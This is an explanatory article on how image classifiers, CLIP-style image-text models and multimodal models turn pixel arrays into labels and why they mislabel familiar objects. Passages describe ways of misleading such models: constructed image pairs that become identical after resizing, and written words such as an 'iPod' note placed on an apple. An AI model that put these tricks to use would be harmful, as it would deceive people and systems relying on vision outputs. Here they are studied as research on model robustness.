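# How machine vision systems represent images and why they can mislabel familiar objects

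## What does a computer receive when it is given a picture?

Machine vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images, such as which objects a photograph contains, where they are and what is happening to them. One of its core tasks is image classification, in which a program called a classifier takes one image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "school bus". Newer systems answer in whole sentences. Both kinds name most everyday objects correctly, but both sometimes mislabel objects that a small child would recognise. Part of the reason is that a person looking at a photograph of a cat sees a cat, whereas the program starts from an array, a block of numbers in rows and columns.

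### From light to numbers

A lens projects the scene onto a sensor, a flat chip with a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell adds up the light that lands on it while the shutter is open and records one total. Because the lens blurs the light a little and each cell has some width, the total is a weighted average of the light around a point. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, writes this process as a single equation, which in slightly simpler symbols is I[n] = (S ∗ h)(n). S is the continuous scene, h is the small blot that a single point of light leaves on the sensor, the star means averaging the scene with h as the weights, and n runs over the positions in the grid. Detail much finer than the spacing of the cells is lost before the computer receives the picture.

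The cells respond to the amount of light but hardly at all to its colour, so most cameras cover the grid with a mosaic of tiny filters, half of them green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. Each cell measures one colour, and software estimates the other two from the neighbouring cells, so about two thirds of the numbers in an ordinary colour photograph are estimates. Every point ends up with three numbers, called pixel values, one for each of the red, green and blue channels. With 8 bits per value, each has 256 possible levels, from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the most the format can hold). A brick-red point might have the values 200, 40 and 30.

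Here is one channel of a very small image, four rows by six columns. It shows pale fence posts with dark gaps between them:

```
200   40  200   40  200   40
200   40  200   40  200   40
200   40  200   40  200   40
200   40  200   40  200   40
```

Real images are longer lists of the same sort. Many classifiers take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection that students often start with, are 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Farhadi and Pratt (2026) point out in *Lecture 2* of a University of Washington course that each value depends on a surface's material, its colour and the light source. A white shirt in shadow can have lower values than a grey one in the sun, and the array does not record how much of each value is due to the shirt and how much to the light.

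### Preparing the array

A photograph from a phone is rarely 224 pixels square, so software has to prepare it. A program first decodes the file. PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation page lists the next steps for ResNet-50, a standard classifier in the PyTorch software library. The software resizes the image so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, crops it to the central 224 by 224, scales the values to run from 0 to 1, and normalises them.

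Most photographs arrive as JPEG files, which don't contain pixel values. When a photograph is saved, the software converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, describes each small block of the picture as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest ones. The rounding saves space, but no decoder can undo it. According to *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021), a decoder unpacks the codes, restores their order, scales the rounded strengths back up, adds the wave patterns together (the inverse discrete cosine transform, which takes most of the computing time) and converts the colours back.

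The JPEG standard does not require every decoder to produce the same array, as *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) notes. *SysNoise* (2023), a study of mismatches between the software that trains a network and the software that runs it, found that three common libraries, OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg, give different pixel values for the same file. Some libraries use a faster, rougher version of the wave-pattern step, and small numerical errors add to the difference.

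Resizing discards far more. The program places a coarser grid over the old one and computes each new value as a weighted average of the old values near it. When a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels is shrunk until its shorter side is 256 pixels long, each new pixel replaces about 137 old ones, and any detail smaller than a new pixel is lost in the average. Halving the fence image by averaging two-by-two blocks makes every new value 120, because each block contains two values of 200 and two of 40. A blank grey card with the value 120 everywhere produces exactly the same array, so no program can tell the two apart after resizing.

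In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) worked out which changes to an image leave its resized version the same, and used them to build pairs of visibly different images for which one question has opposite correct answers. A multimodal model (a language model that also takes images as input) then receives bit-for-bit identical arrays for both images. They screened 20 image-preparation set-ups, and 17 allowed such a pair. The pairs prove that a wrong answer can be determined before the model computes anything, but because they were constructed, they do not show how often everyday mistakes come from lost detail.

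Programs also differ in how they average. The crudest rule, nearest-neighbour, keeps one old value for each new pixel and drops the rest. If a program keeps every second column of the fence, the result is a solid pale 200 when it starts from the first column and a solid dark 40 when it starts from the second. False patterns that come from skipping over fine detail are called aliasing. The usual protection is to blur the picture first, over a wider area for larger reductions. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, shrank a picture of a circle eightfold and found that the Pillow library widened the blur, while OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch at their default settings did not and gave results close to plain skipping.

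For a time, PyTorch even resized the same picture differently depending on whether the program held it as a Pillow image or as one of PyTorch's own arrays. An early edition of PyTorch's *Resize* page warned that this could significantly affect a network's performance. A later edition says that version 0.17 changed the default so that the two agree, so code that relied on the old default for arrays can now produce different numbers from an unchanged file. Halving an image twice also does not, in general, give the same result as reducing it to a quarter in one step, as Shocher shows. In a test on 50 image crops reduced from 2,047 to 255 pixels with standard libraries, some of a classifier's top labels changed depending on whether the reduction took one step or several.

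Cropping removes whole regions of the picture. The photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels becomes 341 by 256 after resizing, and the central square of 224 keeps only about 57 per cent of that, so a dog at the left edge is not in the array. ResNet-50 also has a newer set of weights (the numbers inside the network that training has fixed), for which the PyTorch page specifies a shorter side of 232 instead of 256. The same crop then keeps about 70 per cent. Omitting the crop is not safe if a network's published accuracy assumes it. *MLModelScope* (2020), a platform for comparing models, measured differences in accuracy of 1.45 to 7.5 per cent from that omission alone.

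The last two steps discard almost nothing. Dividing by 255 scales every value to between 0 and 1. Normalising then subtracts a fixed mean from each channel (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue) and divides by a fixed standard deviation (0.229, 0.224, 0.225), which leaves the channels centred near zero and spread over similar ranges. The brick-red point with values 200, 40 and 30 becomes roughly 1.31, −1.34 and −1.28. Anyone who knows the constants can reverse the calculation. If a program mistakenly normalises before dividing by 255, the red value comes out at about 3.4 instead of 1.31, which is outside the range of correctly prepared values (about −2.1 to 2.6).

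*From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (Iglovikov, 2026), a November 2026 speed test of eight preparation programs, still used the same constants. It cautions that two programs can follow the same recipe and produce different pixels, because crop offsets, padding, interpolation and arithmetic vary. No recipe works for every model, because the right preparation depends on how the model was trained, and the wrong one can lead to incorrect outputs (PyTorch, *Models and pre-trained weights*).

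*SysNoise* measured how much these differences in preparation affect accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that classifiers sort into 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 labelled 76.39 per cent of the test images correctly when the software matched its training. A different decoder lowered accuracy by 0.98 percentage points on average, and a different resizing method lowered it by 0.75. All the mismatches together lowered it by 3.95 points, though that figure includes some inside the network itself, such as lower numerical precision. In a separate test, a ResNet-50 trained with Pillow's "bilinear" resizing scored 76.57 per cent with that method and 75.35 per cent with the OpenCV method of the same name. A tiny network designed for microcontrollers lost up to 9.3 points from resizing alone. The losses are modest for the larger networks, and preparation cannot be the main reason why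 machines mislabel things, but it did change some of the labels given to the same photographs.

### Why close arrays can show different things

If two arrays from one file can differ, we need a way to measure how much a difference matters. The obvious candidate is Euclidean distance. To calculate it, we subtract each number in one array from the number in the same place in the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

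d(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

If 10 is added to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image in which no value exceeds 245, the picture becomes slightly brighter but shows the same object. Its Euclidean distance from the original is √(150,528 × 10²), or about 3,880. If instead a patch of 20 by 20 pixels is painted over so that each of its values changes by 100, 1,200 numbers change and the distance is √(1,200 × 100²), or about 3,464. The patch covers less than one per cent of the picture, but it may cover the whole of a distant bird, or the digit that makes a road sign read 30 and not 80. By this measure, the picture without the bird is closer to the original than the brighter picture with the bird. Normalising does not correct this, because it subtracts the same constants from every image and leaves the extra brightness in place.

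Small movements are a bigger problem. If the fence shifts sideways by one pixel, posts stand where gaps were, and all 24 numbers change by 160. The distance between the fence and its shifted copy is about 784, twice the distance between the fence and the blank grey card (about 392). The effect is usually milder in photographs, because they contain smooth areas where neighbouring values are alike. Even so, *Not just a matter of semantics* (2018), a comparison of visual similarity with similarity of meaning, notes that a one-pixel shift significantly changes an image's distance to other images and to its own unshifted version. When the camera moves, almost every number in the array can change.

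However, the formula compares each position only with the same position in the other array. Scrambling the pixels of two photographs in the same random order turns both into meaningless speckle but leaves the distance between them unchanged. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) states more formally that such measures treat pixels as independent of one another, whereas human judgements of likeness depend on how they are arranged.

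This makes pixel distance unsuitable for a simple classifier that gives each new image the label of the nearest image in a large labelled set. Farhadi and Pratt teach this method but tell students that nobody uses it with pixel distance. They show a portrait and three altered copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted, all at the same distance from the original. Storing more examples would not solve the problem in practice. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10³⁰⁸ different 32-by-32-pixel images, compared with some 10⁹⁷ elementary particles in the visible universe by the lecture's figure.

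The array holds only brightness values in a fixed order. No number in it marks where the cat stops and the sofa begins, or labels the animal as a cat. The values change sharply at the cat's outline, but they also change sharply at the stripes in its fur and at the edge of its shadow, and they may barely change where grey fur lies against a grey cushion. A program has to compute the object's extent and name from the values and their arrangement. There is no obvious way to write the rules for this by hand, so classifiers get them from labelled examples.

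## How does a classifier turn pixel values into a label?

A classifier uses an array of pixel values to calculate a score for every label on its list. The steps of the calculation are fixed, but they use millions of weights, whose values come from training on labelled photographs. Most of the calculation converts the array into an embedding, a shorter list of numbers. Two photographs of mugs should have similar embeddings even if their pixel values differ greatly. A brief last step compares the embedding with each label. The two dominant designs for computing the embedding are the convolutional network and the vision transformer.

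### Convolution

A convolutional network begins with small local sums. A filter is a little grid of weights, often three by three. The program lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the nine products. The filter below has columns of −1, 0 and 1, and it lies over a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right:

```
   filter           pixels           products
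-1   0   1      10   10  200      -10    0  200
-1   0   1      10   10  200      -10    0  200
-1   0   1      10   10  200      -10    0  200
```

Each row of products adds up to 190, so the total is 570. On a patch of uniform brightness, the negative and positive weights cancel and the total is 0. If the bright column is on the left instead (200, 10, 10), the total is −570. The filter measures how much brighter the right side of a patch is than the left, and a large positive or negative total marks a vertical edge.

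The program then moves the filter along by one pixel, repeats the sum, and continues until it has covered the image. The totals form a new grid, called a feature map, with large values wherever the image contains the filter's pattern. One filter can't distinguish every pattern. The edge filter, for example, gives 0 everywhere on both a blank card and the fence from the previous section, whose columns alternate between 200 and 40, because the columns under its left and right sides are always equal. A filter with columns −1, 2 and −1 distinguishes the two images, because it gives 960 when centred on a fence post, −960 when centred on a gap, and 0 on the card. ResNet-50 applies 64 filters in its first layer, each seven by seven pixels and three colour channels deep. Engineers choose the number and size of the filters, and training sets their weights.

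Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes a convolutional layer as a weighted sum that is restricted, because each total depends on one small neighbourhood, and shared, because the same weights are used at every position. A three-by-three colour filter has 27 weights, while a unit connected to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image would need 150,528. Sharing the weights also helps with the shifted fence, where moving the picture by one pixel changed every number. If a mug moves across the image, the pattern that its edge leaves in the feature map moves with it and otherwise stays the same.

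Next, the network replaces every negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. The 570 stays and the −570 becomes 0. Without this step, a stack of filters would be equivalent to a single larger filter, so extra layers would add nothing.

The second layer applies its own filters to the feature maps of the first, so it can combine edges into corners and curves. Each layer's values also depend on a larger area of the image, from three by three pixels in the first layer to five by five in the second and seven by seven in the third. Pooling enlarges this area faster. Max pooling divides a map into small blocks, commonly two by two, and keeps only the largest value in each. A strong value can then shift within its block without changing the result, but not into the next block. After many layers, a single value can depend on most of the image. It may be large when, say, a curved handle joins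 an upright side, though few features are this easy to describe.

In ResNet-50, the grid shrinks in stages from 224 by 224 positions to 7 by 7, while the number of channels grows from 3 to 2,048. The network then averages each of the 2,048 final channels over its 49 positions. This produces the embedding, which has 2,048 numbers in place of the original 150,528. The averaging discards most of the information about where each feature occurred in the picture, so the embedding is suited to naming an object but not to picking it up.

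### Patches and attention

The vision transformer does without most of this machinery. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network designed for text, to images with as few changes as they could. Their model receives a sequence of square image patches in place of the words or word fragments that a language model receives.

A 224 by 224 image cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels yields 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values. The network multiplies these by a table of trained weights to get a new list, which also has 768 numbers in ViT-Base, the smallest version, and 1,024 or 1,280 in the larger ones. To each list it adds another trained list that stands for the patch's position. Without these position lists, a photograph and a jumble of its patches would get identical scores, because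 the rest of the network treats the patches as an unordered collection. The network also includes one extra list, the class token, which belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image.

The patches exchange information through attention. From each of the 197 lists, a layer computes three shorter ones, the query, the key and the value. To update patch i, it multiplies the query of i with the key of every patch j, number by number, and adds up the products. The larger the sum, the better the match. A formula called softmax, worked through below, turns the matches into positive weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one, and the layer then mixes the values in those proportions:

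new information for patch i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · valueⱼ

For a patch that contains part of a mug's handle, training may have produced queries and keys that give large weights to patches containing the rim, even distant ones. The layer adds the mixture to the patch's old list, then passes each list separately through the layer's own small network. Each layer of ViT-Base runs 12 attention calculations in parallel, each with its own learned weights. The model has 12 such layers and 86 million learned weights in all. The class token's final list is the embedding.

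The model uses patches to reduce computation. Attention compares every item with every other, so each calculation takes about 38,000 comparisons with 196 patches, but would take about 2.5 billion with 50,176 single pixels.

Engineers build fewer assumptions about images into a vision transformer than into a convolutional network. A convolutional layer can only combine neighbouring values, and it treats every position alike. A vision transformer has to learn from the training images even which patches are neighbours, because its position lists initially carry no information about the layout of the grid. This is a disadvantage when there are relatively few training images. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone, with about 1.3 million images, their transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size. After pre-training on 14 million to 300 million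 images, the transformers scored higher than the ResNets, and the best one reached 88.55 per cent on ImageNet. It also needed about a quarter of the computing time of the large ResNet they compared it with. Transformers have been gradually replacing convolutional networks since then, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Computers Are Getting Much Better at Image Recognition*, though both remain in use and some networks combine them.

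### From the embedding to a name

The last step is the same in both designs. For each label the classifier stores a class vector, a list of weights as long as the embedding. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and usually adds a constant. The result is the logit, the raw score for that label:

zₖ = wₖ · e + bₖ

Here e is the embedding, wₖ is the vector for label k, and bₖ is the constant. ResNet-50 has 1,000 label vectors of 2,048 numbers each, so this step alone uses about two million weights.

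Suppose that a toy classifier has only three labels, an embedding of three numbers, e = (2, 1, 0.5), and no constants. If the vector for "mug" is (1, 0.5, −1), the logit is 2 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718, and unrelated to the embedding) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides by the total so that they sum to one:

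pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

| Label | Class vector | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mug | (1, 0.5, −1) | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 |
| bowl | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| bucket | (0.2, −0.5, 0.4) | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 |

The classifier returns "mug". The program could have picked this label from the logits alone, because softmax never changes the order of the labels. Softmax shows how far ahead the top label is, which depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three logits therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling them keeps the same label but doubles the differences, which raises the probability of "mug" from 0.66 to 0.86.

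A weighted sum is so simple that it can tell a mug from a bowl only if the embedding already separates them. Researchers check this by linear probing, in which they freeze the network and train only the class vectors. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3 per cent on ImageNet by this method, close to the best scores of networks trained with no frozen weights.

### How training sets the weights

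Before training, the weights are random and so are the labels. Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, and classifiers generally use the cross-entropy loss. For one image it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label:

L = −ln p(correct label)

If the photograph shows a mug, the toy classifier's loss is −ln 0.66, or about 0.42. If it shows a bucket, the loss is −ln 0.10, or about 2.3. A probability of 1 for the right label would give a loss of zero. A classifier that spread its probability evenly over 1,000 labels would have a loss of about 6.9 on every image.

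Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. The program moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction. For the class vectors the rule turns out to be simple:

wₖ ← wₖ − η (pₖ − yₖ) e

where yₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. For "mug", pₖ − yₖ is −0.34, so the update adds a little of the embedding to the "mug" vector. It subtracts a little of the same embedding from the other two. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single step moves the three logits from 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 to about 2.18, 0.87 and 0.05. The probability of "mug" rises to 0.72, and the loss falls from 0.42 to 0.33.

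The rest of the network is trained the same way. Backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the loss back through the logits and the embedding to the first filters, to compute a gradient for each weight. If a slightly stronger edge filter would have made mugs easier to tell from bowls, training adjusts its weights to strengthen it.

A step that helps the program classify one mug may make it worse at classifying the next, so the program averages the gradient over a batch of images, takes a step, and repeats with another batch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used batches of 4,096 images. The rule for computing each step also affects accuracy. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated search for better rules. The search found Lion, which changes every weight by the same amount and uses the gradients only to set the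 direction of each change. Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of vision transformers by up to 2 per cent compared with a standard rule.

A large enough network can memorise its training images, so its loss on them can fall even if it has learned nothing that applies to other images. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on images that they kept out of training.

### ImageNet

Much of the field's progress has been on one image collection, ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues began in 2007 by paying online workers to label photographs from the web. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) reports that it grew to over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories. Nearly everyone uses a smaller part with 1,000 classes, which comes from an annual contest that started in 2010. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) gives its size as 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images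 and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. Published scores usually refer to the validation images, so one percentage point is 500 photographs.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose highest-scoring label is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct label is among the five highest-scoring labels. Top-5 accuracy makes some sense for photographs that contain several objects but have only one label. For example, a picture of a desk may be labelled "mouse" while the classifier's highest-scoring label is "keyboard". But top-5 accuracy also counts a picture of a mug as correct when "mug" ranks fifth, which is not recognition in any everyday sense.

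In 2010 the winning program had a top-5 error of 28.2 per cent. Two years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a convolutional network with eight layers of weights, 60 million in all. They trained it on two consumer graphics cards for five to six days, going through the training images 90 times. Its top-5 error was 15.3 per cent, almost 11 points below the runner-up's. (Birchfield's table of winners gives 16.4 per cent, the score of a version that used no images from outside the contest.) Convolution and backpropagation already existed, but the Toronto group had far more labelled images than earlier researchers and enough computing power to use them. Within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

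The error then fell to 3.57 per cent in 2015, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports, and to 2.25 per cent in 2017, the last year in Birchfield's table. Human error on this task is usually put at about 5 per cent.

Top-1 accuracy has had more room to rise, but its gains have slowed too. *OmniVec* (2023), a network trained on video, sound, text and three-dimensional scans as well as photographs, reached 92.4 per cent, the highest figure that a paper reports consistently. Its successor may have passed that, but *OmniVec2* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2025) gives its ImageNet accuracy as 89.3 per cent in one place and 93.6 in another. Before OmniVec, Chen and colleagues had raised the record from 91.0 to 91.1 per cent, a difference of about 50 photographs. Public rankings are incomplete and lag behind the papers. Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026) still ranked a model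 with 91.0 per cent first in its May update. Among classifiers that anyone can download, EVA-02, a vision transformer with 305 million weights, scores 90.05 per cent top-1 and 99.04 per cent top-5, according to its page on the model-hosting site Hugging Face.

Some of ImageNet's labels are wrong, which accounts for part of the remaining gap. A gain of a tenth of a point at this level is therefore weak evidence that one network recognises objects better than another. Many classifiers in use are well below the record, and one small enough to run on a phone may mislabel one photograph in four.

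### The answer has to come from the list

Softmax divides a total probability of one among the labels on the list, leaving none for "none of these". Given a photograph of a teapot, the toy classifier still returns "mug", "bowl" or "bucket". ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than 100 breeds of dog but no giraffe, so an ImageNet classifier mislabels every photograph of a giraffe, however clear the picture.

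The same thing happens with ImageNet's own images. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel 31,250 validation images from 625 of the classes. In 1,345 of them, or 4.3 per cent, the annotators found no object from any of the 1,000 classes, but a classifier must still choose one of those classes. Because no answer could be right, Kisel and colleagues counted every answer on these images as correct, whereas under the original labels only one particular wrong answer counts as correct.

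Rejecting any image whose highest probability is low catches some such cases, but it misses others because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Logits of −3, −8 and −9 give the first label a probability of 0.99, and so do logits of 9, 4 and 3. A teapot that slightly resembles a mug, and hardly resembles a bowl or bucket at all, can therefore be classified as a mug with a probability near 1.

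The list of classes also determines how specific the answer is. If a classifier gives a probability of 0.2 to each of three dog breeds and 0.4 to "studio couch", its top-1 answer is "studio couch", even though the dog breeds total 0.6. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026), which tested 40 classifiers with ImageNet accuracies from 63.1 to 88.9 per cent, handled this by adding up the probabilities of all classes for the same everyday object before choosing the answer.

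### What a probability of 0.9 is worth

Softmax outputs have the form of probabilities, but the formula doesn't make them match how often the classifier is right. If they do match, the classifier is calibrated, so 90 per cent of the images whose top label gets a probability of 0.9 have that label. *h-calibration* (2025) defines confidence calibration this way, as agreement between the highest probability and the chance of being correct.

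The common measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the images into groups by the classifier's top probability, take the gap between average probability and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ_g (n_g / N) · | accuracy_g − confidence_g |

For example, a classifier might label 200 images, giving its answer a probability of 0.9 on 100 of them and 0.6 on the other 100. If 80 answers in the first group and 65 in the second are right, the gaps between probability and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, and the calibration error is their average, 0.075. This single figure doesn't show that the classifier is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. *V-ECE* (2026) shows how to split the error into an overconfident and an underconfident part when there are two labels. The difference matters to anyone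 who has to act on the answers, because an overconfident classifier gives too little warning of its mistakes.

For years the standard finding was that modern networks were overconfident, meaning that their probabilities tended to be too high. *h-calibration* recounts earlier experiments that found them more accurate than older, shallower networks but worse calibrated. One possible cause is that a network that already labels nearly all its training images correctly can lower the loss further just by making the logits larger. In the toy example, doubling the logits raised the probability of "mug" from 0.66 to 0.86 without any new evidence about the object.

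*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested newer networks on ImageNet and found that they tend to be underconfident on images like those in their training set. In that test, the more accurate networks had larger calibration errors. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, was right on 86.2 per cent of the images and had a calibration error of 0.094, while a vision transformer that was right on 81.8 per cent had an error of 0.038. So a buyer who picks the most accurate classifier may well get less reliable probabilities.

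Underconfidence is the safer fault, but it can't be relied on, because those results concern familiar kinds of images. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that blur, noise and other damage can make overconfidence more visible. An engineer can correct the average confidence by dividing all the logits by a positive constant, chosen so that the probabilities fit a set of labelled images, but the same constant may not fit other images. The division also doesn't change any labels, because it keeps the logits in the same order. Even perfect calibration applies only to groups of images. Among 1,000 images that a calibrated classifier labels with a probability of 0.99, about ten have the wrong label, and the probability does not show which ten.

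### Anything that predicts the label counts as evidence

The update rule for the class vectors uses the probabilities, the correct label and the embedding, but has no term for whether a feature is part of the object. Suppose that most photographs of buckets in a training set were taken on lawns, and that one number in the embedding is large when there is grass in the picture. Each bucket photograph adds a little of its whole embedding to the "bucket" vector, which raises that vector's weight for grass. Photographs of mugs and bowls on grass would lower the weight again, and the effects would roughly cancel if those photographs were equally common. They are usually rarer, so the weight grows and grass becomes evidence for "bucket". Backpropagation also adjusts the earlier layers to detect grass more reliably, because that lowers the loss.

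People also use context, and a classifier that gives some weight to the lawn is statistically justified, because grass predicts buckets in this collection. But grass has nothing to do with what makes an object a bucket. The computer scientist Andrew Ilyas, quoted by Smithsonian magazine, calls such cues "lazy shortcuts". The standard accuracy test is poorly suited to exposing them, because researchers usually draw the test photographs from the same sources as the training photographs. The buckets in the test photographs therefore also stand on lawns, and relying on grass raises the score.

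## How do models that describe images in words name an object?

A classifier can return only the labels on its list, and people have to label its training photographs by hand. An image-text model instead learns from pictures that already have text beside them, and the web holds hundreds of millions of these. It learns to score how well a caption fits an image. A multimodal model writes its answer in words, and its first stage is often the part of an image-text model that processes images. Neither model needs a fixed list of labels, but using language introduces new kinds of mistakes.

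### Matching images with captions

The best-known image-text model is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and texts by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, with at most 20,000 pairs for each. They first tried training a network to write each image's caption, but it learned slowly because the same photograph of a dog could have many different captions. A simpler network that predicted only which words the caption contained, in no particular order, learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times as fast. Training the network to match images with their texts instead made learning about four times faster again.

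CLIP therefore has two networks. An image encoder, either a ResNet or a vision transformer, turns the picture into an embedding, and a text encoder (another transformer) does the same for the caption. A last table of weights on each side brings the two embeddings to the same length. The program then compares them by cosine similarity:

s(image, text) = (e_image · e_text) / (|e_image| |e_text|)

The dot stands for the same sum of products as in a logit, and the bars stand for the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

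From a batch of N pairs, the program computes N × N scores, of which only N belong to real pairs. In this made-up batch of three, the real pairs lie on the diagonal:

| | "my new mug" | "an apple on a desk" | "our dog at the beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of a mug | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| photo of an apple | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| photo of a dog | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Training should raise the three scores on the diagonal and lower the other six. The program multiplies every score by a scale factor, applies softmax along each row and computes the cross-entropy loss with the true caption as the correct label. With a scale factor of 10, the logits for the mug photo are 3, 2 and 1. Its true caption gets a probability of 0.67, for a loss of 0.41. The program then repeats the calculation down each column, with the true photo as the correct label. For the caption "My new mug", the true photo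 gets a probability of 0.59, for a loss of 0.52. The total loss is the average over all rows and columns. Gradient descent adjusts both encoders together, which moves the embeddings of true pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion scores at every step. For each photograph, the program treats every caption in the batch except its own as wrong, even one that would suit it. The program has no rule about which part of a picture should match the text, so anything visible that helps to find the right caption lowers the loss.

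### A list of captions as a classifier

To turn CLIP into a classifier, a user writes one caption for each label, such as "A photo of a mug." The text encoder converts each caption into an embedding, and these embeddings replace the trained class vectors in an ordinary classifier. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples of the classes.

Suppose a photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the caption for "mug", 0.27 with "bowl" and 0.22 with "bucket". Applying softmax directly to these numbers would give each label a probability of about a third. CLIP first multiplies them by a scale factor, which it learns during training, up to a limit of 100. At that limit the logits are 30, 27 and 22, and "mug" gets a probability of 0.95, even though its similarity is only 0.03 higher than that of "bowl".

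Radford and colleagues reached 76.2 per cent top-1 accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50 even though CLIP had used none of ImageNet's labelled training images. CLIP's accuracy also fell less than that of comparable ImageNet classifiers when the kind of photograph changed. A user can add "giraffe" to the list by typing it, but CLIP will still label a teapot as a mug, bowl or bucket if nobody has added a caption for teapots.

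The wording of the captions affects the result too. ImageNet has one class for crane the bird and another for crane the machine, and the word alone doesn't show which is meant. Writing "A photo of a" before each label raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different wordings added another 3.5. The photographs were the same, so some of the earlier mistakes came from the text alone. CLIP was also poor at counting objects and recognising German traffic signs, which people without special training do reliably.

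### From patches to words

A multimodal model can answer the question "What is this?" without a list of captions. Most have three parts: an image encoder, a connecting layer and a language model. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) examined a small one, LLaVA-OneVision-S, in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. Its encoder, SigLIP, learned from images and captions much as CLIP did, and represents an image as lists of 1,152 numbers each. The connecting layer converts each list into a new list of 896 numbers, the length that the language model uses for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model can then take in the converted lists and the question as a single sequence.

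The language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, applies softmax and picks a token. It adds the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

p(answer | image, question) = Πₜ p(tokenₜ | image, question, earlier tokens)

The label "mug" therefore competes with the whole vocabulary. The model can also answer "a teapot", "some kind of cup" or "I can't tell".

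But in many of these models, the language model learned from text alone before it received any images, though developers train some others on text and images together from the start. In text, "dog" and "four legs" often occur together, so the weights already make "four" a likely answer to a question about a dog's legs. As a simplification, suppose this association adds 5 to the logit of "four", while the patches that show a dog with five legs add 2 to the logit of "five". Softmax over the two words then gives "four" a probability of 0.95. The output does not show how much of that probability came from the picture.

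### Words written in the picture

Web captions often repeat words visible in the photograph, such as the name on a shop front or the title of a book. Reading these words helps a model match images to captions, and Radford and colleagues found that CLIP learned to read without separate training. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI showed that this ability can cause mislabelling. When they stuck a handwritten note with the word "iPod" on an apple, CLIP labelled the picture "iPod". The label matched the word in the picture, and CLIP's similarity score does not distinguish between what an object is and what is written on it.

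Models newer than the first version of CLIP still have this problem. *SCAM* (2025) tested such models on 1,162 real photographs that contained misleading words and covered hundreds of kinds of objects. The words significantly reduced accuracy, including in large multimodal models. Those whose image encoders were already vulnerable were especially affected. Multimodal models with larger language models were less vulnerable and also understood the text better, so a model doesn't have to read badly to name the object correctly. Text added by computer had much the same effect as handwriting.

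### When the usual answer replaces the visible one

Vo and colleagues tested whether a familiar subject can mislead a model without any false words in the picture. They changed one detail of well-known things, for example adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to an Adidas-style logo. They then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" People checked the generated pictures and rejected the debatable ones. The set has 1,392 images, with each picture included in three sizes. The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, among the strongest available in the spring of 2025.

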